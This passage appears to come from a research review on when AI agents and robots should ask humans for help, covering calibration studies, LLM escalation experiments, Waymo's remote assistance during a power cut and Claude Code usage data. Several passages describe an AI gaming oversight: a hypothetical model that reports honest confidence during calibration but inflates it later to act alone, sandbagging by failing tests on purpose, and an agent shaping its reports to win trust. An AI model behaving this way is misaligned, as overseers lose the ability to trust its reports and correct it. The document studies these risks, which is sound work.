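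*INSIGHT* (2025) concludes that conformal prediction is a useful baseline, but that robots acting over many steps need methods designed for them. It describes a robot that learns when to ask for help from how its uncertainty changes over time.

### Kinds of case that do worse than average

A robot can meet its target on average while failing nearly every time in one kind of case. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer when there were two drawers. The person could have meant either, but the model was biased towards the top one, and KnowNo kept only that option. The person did mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success. Someone who always meant the middle drawer could have found the soda in the wrong place every time, even if the robot succeeded in 85% of its tasks overall.

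Yuan and colleagues address this by scoring each calibration case on the option in which the model has the least confidence, out of those that fit the instruction. The threshold then has to be low enough to keep all the options that fit, so the robot is more likely to ask which drawer the person means than to guess.

The rare cases may also be the most important. In Liu and Du's test, 49 quotes were risky even though they broke none of the fixed pricing rules. The sales assistant sent 34 of them to the salesperson or a manager but missed the other 15, or 31%, although the designers had aimed for an error rate of 10%.

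Setting a separate threshold for each kind of case can guarantee a limit on errors within each kind. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for a system that rewords a robot's instructions, which sometimes makes the robot perform worse. It sets the threshold using only calibration cases in which the rewording did harm, which limits how often the system allows harmful rewording. But someone has to know in advance which kinds of case to separate, and collect enough examples of each. Limiting errors to 5% in one kind of case takes at least 19 examples with this method, and there may not be that many of a rare failure.

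### People who answer wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, and Ren and colleagues ensured this in their experiments. If the person instead picked a wrong option in 5% of requests, the success rate of a robot that asked in 67% of cases would fall by up to 3.4 percentage points, and its guarantee would drop from 85% to about 82%. With GPT-3.5, the robot asked in 86% of cases, so the loss would be up to 4.3 points. Unreliable confidence estimates can therefore lead to more errors, because the robot sends more decisions to someone who makes mistakes. People may also answer less carefully when a robot asks them about nearly everything.

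Learning to defer, an approach that Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) helped develop, trains a separate rule on both the machine's errors and the expert's to choose which of them should decide each case. If the machine is right 70% of the time on some kind of case, the rule should leave the decision to the machine when the expert is right 60% of the time and hand it over when the expert is right 95% of the time. KnowNo would treat both experts alike. But learning to defer needs a record of the expert's decisions, while KnowNo needs only the right answers. A learned rule also has no guaranteed success rate unless someone tests it separately, and it may no longer fit when a different expert takes over. Liu and Du describe their own thresholds as a version of this approach that needs no training, although they use only the machine's confidence, not the expert's errors.

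### When conditions or the model change

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the robot from the nine-case example moves to a home where people use unfamiliar names for things, and the right answer now gets a confidence below 0.30 in 40% of cases. The failure rate rises from 20% to 40%. If the model is confident in a wrong option in those cases, only that option passes the threshold, so the robot doesn't ask for help more often. Requests for help might reveal part of the problem, because people would more often say that none of the options was right, but the robot gets no such answer when it acts alone.

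A change in the model can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's corrections and uses them as examples, which changes both its movements and its uncertainty estimates. The team therefore recalibrates it with new cases after every update. With this recalibration, the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often as its memory grew.

Recalibration becomes more important when training rewards a model for asking less. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains a robot's language model to keep fewer options, so the robot needs less help. This could make the model overconfident, but the threshold is recalibrated after training. If the model has learned to give right answers low scores, the threshold falls and the robot asks for help more often.

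That protection fails if the model behaves differently during calibration than in use. Suppose a model gains by acting alone and can tell when someone is calibrating it. It could report its confidence honestly in the nine calibration cases, which would set the threshold at 0.30. Later, when its honest estimates are 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it could report 0.75 and 0.15, leaving only the plastic bowl above the threshold, and the robot would act without asking. Conformal prediction can correct for deliberate exaggeration as well as for miscalibration, but only if the model exaggerates in the same way during calibration, so that the threshold takes it into account. The model in KnowNo had no incentive to change its reports between calibration and use, because Ren and colleagues used an existing language model that gained nothing when the robot acted alone.

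## Language models told to act or escalate

In KnowNo, researchers set the threshold from test data, and the language model only had to supply a confidence for each option. A language model working as an agent usually has to choose its own threshold and estimate how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured both the thresholds and the estimates in eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT, Llama and Mistral families.

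### Inferring a threshold from choices

The models predicted decisions that people had already made: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the decision to a person.

In most runs, the model also received a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to how often a model escalated at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate as the model's implied threshold. They then removed the hint. If a model escalated as often as it had when the hint implied 85% accuracy, they took 85% as the model's own estimate of its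 accuracy.

The models never stated a confidence, so both figures are inferred from their choices. The self-estimate is correct only if a model uses its own belief the same way it uses a figure given in the prompt.

The basic prompt did not say how bad an error or an escalation would be, so no threshold was correct, and the results show how each model weighted the two. The last column of the table gives how many times worse an error was than an escalation under that weighting, calculated by applying the threshold rule to the published figures.

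| Model | Implied threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None fits |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so no error, however serious, could justify the behaviour. These values are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The differences between models are still large, and model size does not explain them. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

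### Wrong estimates and inconsistent thresholds

Separately, the models often misjudged their own accuracy. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, but their inferred self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. However, it underestimated itself by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated itself by up to 27 on some Wikipedia comments.

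A model's self-estimate did not predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated itself but also had one of the highest thresholds, while GPT-5-mini had a nearly correct average self-estimate and the lowest threshold. The two errors can offset each other, so an overconfident model with an excessive threshold may escalate about as often as it should, though not necessarily on the right cases.

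DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%, and also let them reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between implementing and escalating, given the accuracy in the hint.

| Change to the basic prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
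|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved only when it was given the cost and also reasoned more. It needed the reasoning to use the cost, but reasoning alone made it act on more of its predictions. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it still reasoned a little at its lowest reasoning setting. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

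Further training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost every choice correctly, even for films, which were not in the training examples.

Training taught the model to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not to make a good one. Without the hint, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. It was still right in about 84% of cases, because the exact accuracy hardly matters at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of four, it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

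In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could complete about half. The models' poor decisions came mostly from overestimating their chances of success, because their choices were roughly rational given the chances they stated.

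This result is compatible with the large differences in thresholds because Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's attitude to risk from its choices, so a cautious model and a bold one could both count as rational. Their study also kept the payoffs fixed. In the experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer, and models barely changed how often they abstained. A model may therefore choose consistently when payoffs are fixed but fail to adjust when they change.

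Some models learned from their failures during the series. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet already had some ability to tell which tasks it could do, but it had been accepting too many contracts to benefit from it. That ability did not improve during the series.

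### Forecasts before, during and after a task

Programming agents may work for many steps before anyone can check the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. Other copies of each model predicted whether each of its attempts would succeed. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some followed the work in progress, and some reviewed the finished change.

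| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were highly overconfident, and seeing the finished work did not help them distinguish successes from failures. Every model's forecasts beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC than its judgments afterward, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. The reviewers also could not run tests, which a programmer would normally do.

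Claude's doubts during a task were no more useful. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but the drop was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Calling a person whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted tasks that were going to succeed at least as often as tasks that were going to fail.

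Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, forecasts fell by about the same amount for successes and failures, so anyone with past results could have made a better correction without changing the prompt. With Claude, forecasts fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes. Claude may have become better at telling successes from failures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

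In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their success after every tool call on about 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after the work than at the first step. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

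The two studies had conflicting results on whether Claude models gain or lose confidence as they work. They used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy to look for problems. Neither study suggests that an agent will reliably notice that it is failing.

### Comparing methods over long tasks

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to forecast success while an agent is still working. One used the probability of success the agent stated at each step, either as given or recalibrated from past results. Another multiplied together the agent's confidence in each action so far. The simplest used only the number of steps taken.

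The experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The limit was six steps for HotpotQA and 50 for ALFWorld. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Forecast | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.588 | 0.549 | 0.498 |
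| Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps predicted failure better than asking the agent how confident it was, because failing attempts tend to continue until they reach the step limit. Llama's stated confidence was higher when it was going to fail. Recalibration reduced its average calibration error to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every step the same 11% chance of success, which made it an example of the calibrated but useless agent described in the first section.

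The ranking changed when another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the HotpotQA questions. Counting steps was no better than chance, but the model's stated confidence was informative, though too high at every step. Lin and colleagues conclude that people need to test these methods in each setting where they plan to use them. Their comparison did not include methods trained on features of whole attempts, which might do better.

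A forecast must also arrive early enough to be useful. On ALFWorld, the first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's attempts and a fifth of the way through Llama's. At that point, each model's confidence in its action averaged about 85%. The agents later undid the damage in about 60% of these attempts, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, mainly because recovering had used up too many steps.

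Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that confidence can predict success because a task is easy, because the agent is near the end, or because this attempt is going well. A single AUROC combines all three effects. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, while the number of steps and the length of the output alone gave 0.79 to 0.86. Training on outcomes improved the model's forecasts, but mostly by helping it recognize difficult tasks.

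### A likely failure that a person cannot repair

An agent can know its exact chance of failure and still not know whether to ask for help. Suppose an agent booking a flight has a 20% chance of success in each of two cases. In the first, it does not know which airport the traveller prefers. In the second, the only suitable flight is probably full. If success is worth 100 points and asking the traveller subtracts 10, asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The traveller's answer could do that in the first case but probably not in the second.

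| | Chance of success if the agent continues | Chance of success if it asks | Value of continuing | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear airport | 20% | 90% | 20 | 80 |
| Flight probably full | 20% | 20% | 20 | 10 |

The agent should ask in the first case but not in the second, because the traveller cannot create an empty seat. The chance of failure is 80% in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them.

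Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make this argument in general terms. They define the advantage of an intervention as

expected value of intervening − expected value of continuing.

In the example, the advantage is 60 in the first case and −10 in the second. A forecast of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues. Recalibrating the forecast does not help, because cases with the same forecast still have the same forecast afterwards.

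Zhang and colleagues measured the advantage by restarting simulated attempts from the same point and trying each option. On ALFWorld, when the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. This evidence comes mainly from one simulated environment where an expert could rescue many failing attempts. Predicting the advantage had a small benefit on two sets of reasoning problems.

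The threshold rule avoids this problem by assuming that the person is always right. The person can then repair every failure, so a higher chance of failure always makes asking more valuable. The Electric Elves model did not need that assumption, because it compared the user's decision quality with the agent's. Many current escalation schemes do not estimate what the person could achieve.

### Choosing the moment to hand over

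An agent on a long task can also hand over now or continue and decide later. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone who receives new information over time must choose when to act. In its setup, a small language model works on an answer and can pass the task to a stronger model rather than to a person.

Let pₜ be the small model's estimated chance of success after t of n steps. Each further step costs c, handing over costs k, a wrong answer costs L, and the stronger model is right with probability q. If the only alternative were to finish alone, the small model should hand over when

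pₜ < q − k/L + (n − t)c/L.

With no steps left and a stronger model that is always right, this is the threshold rule. But the small model can also take one more step and then choose again. Let Vₜ(p) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards. Before the last step,

Vₜ(p) = min{ k + (1 − q)L, c + E[Vₜ₊₁(pₜ₊₁)] }.

The model should hand over when the expected cost of doing so now is lower than the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of making the best choice afterwards. At the last step, it should hand over if the expected cost of doing so is lower than (1 − p)L, the expected cost of giving the answer alone.

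Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and the helper is always right. The agent loses 100 points for an error, 10 for handing over, and 1 for taking another step, which will show whether it would succeed. Handing over now loses 10 points. Taking the step first loses 1 point plus a 40% chance of losing 10 more, or 5 on average, so the agent should wait even though its confidence is far below the usual threshold of 0.90.

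If the next step also has a 10% chance of causing irreversible damage, counted as a loss of 100, then waiting has an expected loss of about 15 and the agent should hand over immediately. Shaikh's model does not include this risk. Lin and colleagues note that handing over is most valuable before an agent takes an irreversible step, so a good forecast that comes afterwards may be of little use.

In Shaikh's simulation of a 40-step task, the simpler rule handed over 62% of cases at the first step and got 93.4% of answers right. The rule that allowed for waiting kept its threshold below 0.10 until the last step, when the threshold jumped to 0.75. This rule handed over 40% of cases and got 96.0% of answers right. That is better than the stronger model's own 90% only because the simulation assumed the stronger model was equally reliable on easy and difficult cases.

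The rule depends on an accurate estimate of pₜ. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model's handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though its confidence had become less reliable.

Shaikh also tested two real models on 257 programming tasks. The estimate came from the probabilities the small model assigned to its words, not from a statement about its confidence. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Handing over partway through produced about 75% correct answers and used roughly as much computation as having the small model finish every task alone. Waiting for complete answers before deciding took about 40% more computation. The test used one fixed threshold instead of the optimal rule, so it does not show how much the optimal rule would add.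 The larger model also failed on 44% of the tasks the small one got wrong, so handing those over could not have helped.

Shaikh's rule assumes that the small model does not change the signal of its competence to influence the decision. It also assumes that the helper responds at once and has a known success rate. If the helper were a person, the agent would have to plan for a late answer, as Friday did.

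### Confidence when nothing is at stake

In these tests, the untrained models gained nothing by stating higher confidence. Even in the contract experiment, a model's forecast did not affect which contracts it received or how much they paid. The results therefore describe errors in self-assessment, including any caused by earlier training, but provide little evidence about what a model would report if a high forecast brought it more work or less supervision.

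Kaddour and colleagues checked whether reviewers favoured changes made by their own model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than those of another model, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Forecasts were too high in every combination, so favouring one's own work does not explain the overconfidence. The check did not test whether forecasts change when the model benefits from them, so a correction based on such tests could fail if forecasts decided which agent received the next job.

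Poor self-knowledge can also make some kinds of deception harder. Barkan and colleagues consider a model that tries to hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low score on a test. To fail the right number of questions on purpose, it has to predict which ones it could answer correctly. An overconfident model would get other questions wrong besides the ones it failed on purpose, so it would score lower than it intended, perhaps low enough for testers to notice. Better calibration would help a model decide when to escalate, but it would also make this kind of deception easier.

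## Waymo cars and Claude Code: requests for human decisions in daily use

Laboratory tests of escalation usually follow one agent at a time and assign the same penalty to each request, however many came before it. In daily use, many agents send their questions to the same few people, who can fall behind, lose concentration or answer wrongly. Two widely used systems provide evidence about daily use: the driverless taxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

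### When a Waymo car asks

A Waymo car drives itself but can send questions to remote staff. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. In the simplest requests, staff check whether the car is clean or occupied. In harder ones, they suggest a path around an obstacle, but they do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. Each person answers a request, usually within seconds, then takes the next one from anywhere in the fleet rather than watching particular cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars.

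For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their cars request human help, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies, so a late answer usually does no harm.

Dark traffic lights were an exception. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. But sometimes a car asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. The office agents' designers had abandoned asking and waiting indefinitely because it caused problems when nobody replied.

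### The power cut of December 20, 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars crossed the dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stopped at dark intersections while waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

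Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion and erratic drivers, but gives no separate figure for cars waiting for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests the cars could usually manage, but does not show how they would have done without help at the intersections where they were unsure enough to ask.

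*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked city transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes. A Waymo car also blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about that car at 5:46 PM.

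The backlog cannot explain every incident, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2:20 PM, well before requests surged. The surge also affected people trying to report blocked roads. According to a summary of a later city hearing, written by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said the surge delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. But the hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

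### Why a cautious threshold failed

A rule for requesting help can suit each car but fail for the fleet, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request and so can answer 20 a minute between them. On an ordinary day, each car has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, which produces an average of ten requests a minute. If the cars become unsure independently of one another, more than 20 requests arrive in fewer than 0.2% of minutes, so ten staff appear to be enough.

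Now a power cut raises each car's chance of asking for help in a given minute to 3%. Each car behaves much as before, but together they make 30 requests a minute at first, and the staff can answer only 20. The queue grows more slowly as it lengthens, because waiting cars don't make new requests. After half an hour, about 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait about ten minutes.

The threshold rule, under which an agent acts alone when its confidence is above 1 − k/L, treats the penalty for asking, k, as fixed, but k grows with the wait for an answer. Suppose the penalty for a wrong decision at an intersection, L, is 1,000 and each minute of waiting there adds 10 to k. An ordinary wait of half a minute makes k 5 and the threshold 0.995. A ten-minute wait during the power cut makes k 100 and lowers the threshold to 0.90. A car that is 98% sure should therefore ask on an ordinary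 day but drive on during the power cut, when keeping the ordinary threshold would make it ask and wait in the queue.

Even if a car had an accurate estimate of its wait, it would ask for help too often, because it would count only its own delay. Each request takes 30 seconds from one of ten staff, which delays each car behind it by three seconds. If 200 more cars ask before the queue clears, the request adds ten minutes of waiting in total, which costs another 100. The best threshold for the whole fleet is therefore about 0.80.

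When the requests themselves push k up, underconfidence no longer looks like the safer fault. It did under the simple rule because needless asking could never waste more than k. Cars stopped in an intersection may also create new problems for other cars. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

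The example leaves out the added danger of intersections when the lights are out and drivers are confused, which favours caution. L may therefore rise along with k, and if both double, the threshold stays the same.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car does seem to have done what Waymo designed it to do, but that design included the confirmation checks. Waymo said it had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. The checks were manageable with a small fleet but became a hazard with a large one, even though a car's confidence at any one intersection may have been reasonable.

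### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that it had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a better remedy than lowering every car's threshold, because hundreds of cars were sending largely the same request. A person can now answer part of it once for all of them, but a wrong answer will also reach them all.

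KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents but could not say how many people it had hired. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, calls for the federal government to require backup remote staff for such emergencies. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its own letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of cars available for rides.

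Extra staff and fewer cars help whatever the cause of the requests, while a map of power cuts helps only with power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. Those cars could not navigate the water, which is a different problem from a slow answer to a request, but a storm also makes many cars need help at the same time.

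### How often Claude Code stops to ask

A programmer who uses Claude Code usually answers questions from an agent working on her own project, so a queue like Waymo's is less likely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude asked for clarification with how often people interrupted it, across about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the sessions but had Claude classify each one, for example by the complexity of the task.

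Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. People also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions increased less steeply. The researchers also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work Claude does between one stop and the next) by the reason for stopping. The most common reasons were these:

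| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
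| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops have little to do with an agent's doubts about its own competence. An agent that needs a password has to ask for it, however confident it is about the rest of the task. An agent that offers a choice between approaches may be able to carry out either but not know which the user prefers, as in the off-switch game.

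Anthropic suggests that Claude's asking more often on complex tasks shows some calibration about its own uncertainty. But the study measured neither stated confidence nor success for these questions, so it cannot show calibration. The pattern is closer to weak evidence of discrimination. An agent that asked at random before a fixed share of its decisions would also ask more often on complex tasks if they involved more decisions.

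Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. To find out whether Claude asked in the right cases, researchers would need to know what it would have done without an answer. They could restart a sample of sessions from the point of the question and let Claude continue alone, as Zhang and colleagues did with simulated tasks. They would also have to check work on which Claude asked nothing, because overconfidence could lead it to make mistakes without asking for help.

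The interruptions roughly indicate how often Claude failed to ask a question. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. If 32% of those interruptions supplied context or corrections, as in the whole sample, the user stepped in with something Claude might have asked for in about 3% of turns. The true share could be lower, because Claude may have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, or higher, because users can't correct mistakes they haven't noticed.

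Anthropic was also studying its own product. It trains Claude to ask clarifying questions and recommends that other developers do the same, so a finding that Claude asks often reflects well on Anthropic. The researchers also argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, which would make Claude Code less convenient. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and the researchers describe the figures' limitations in detail. But outsiders cannot inspect the sessions, and Claude's mistakes about its own work could affect the classifications. The researchers found one such mistake when they checked a separate sample of Claude's actions in other companies' software, where Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was.

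### What experience does to supervision

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Unlike the questions Claude itself decides to ask, these requests appear however confident it is. Users can choose to approve everything automatically instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

One explanation is that people tire of approving actions that are nearly always fine. According to a later Anthropic report, the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which would mean many approvals. Anthropic's researchers offer the more favourable explanation that experienced users may have replaced approval in advance with active monitoring. These users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

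Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributes. The higher rate of interruption shows that experienced users were paying some attention, but not that they caught a larger share of Claude's mistakes, because they may have been attempting harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. The comparison is also between accounts with different amounts of use, and people who reached 750 sessions probably trusted the tool more than those who gave up early.

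Within Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This suggests that less intervention did not hurt results overall, although Claude again judged success. Software is also a favourable case, because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

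### The person who answers

Remote staff can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that six vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

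Waymo's cars can reject bad advice, but that did not help here, and Markey's report cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist on it. But it asks a person what it is looking at because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Agents in general are therefore most vulnerable to a person's mistakes in the cases they choose to hand over.

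Frequent, mostly harmless requests can make those mistakes more likely and harder to find. Waymo says in its letter that it judges its remote staff on the correctness and speed of a sample of their answers, and that a mistake leads to immediate decertification and retraining. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 98% of confirmation requests. Someone who always answered "yes" without looking would be very fast and right 98% of the time, and a reviewer who checked 30 of their answers at random would have a 55% chance of finding no mistakes. To measure whether people are looking, a company would have to check separately how often they answer "no" when they should.

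An agent can make better use of a person's attention by asking about fewer actions, provided it chooses them well. Suppose that a programmer's agent takes 100 actions a day, of which two are harmful. If it asks about all of them, she skims the requests and catches 30% of the harmful actions, or 0.6 a day. If it asks only about the 20 it is least sure of, and these include 80% of the harmful ones, she has time to read each request carefully and might catch 90% of the harmful actions she sees, or about 1.4 a day. But if the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, the 20 requests will include only 20% of the harmful actions on average, and she will catch fewer than 0.4 a day, which is worse than if it had asked about everything.

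An agent that states its confidence can also mislead people about how much to rely on it. Suppose a person decides correctly 85% of the time on her own and accepts the agent's recommendation whenever it claims to be more reliable than that. An overconfident agent that claims 95% but is right 75% of the time lowers her success rate to 75%. With an underconfident agent that claims 75% but is right 95% of the time, she decides for herself and stays at 85%, when she could have reached 95% by accepting its recommendations.

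She could discover either error by recording how often the agent is right. Over 20 decisions, an agent averages one mistake if it is right 95% of the time and five if it is right 75% of the time. A programmer who tests the code can collect such a record within days. This is harder for Waymo's remote staff, who move on to another car within seconds and may never learn what happened at the intersection. The company logs every interaction, so it can compare their answers with the outcomes even if they cannot.

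## The Confidence Game: an agent that gains by being trusted

A person who keeps a record of an agent's successes can learn how far to discount its claims. This is harder if the agent gains whenever she relies on it, because it then has a reason to choose its reports for their effect on her. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the receiver cannot verify it and the sender can lie without any direct cost (Kartik, 2009, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). An agent's claim to be 90% sure about one task is close to cheap talk, since she cannot tell from a single success or failure whether the figure was honest.

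*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk carries less information as the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's. The result describes equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the two sides want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are directly opposed, the messages carry no information. Between these extremes, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

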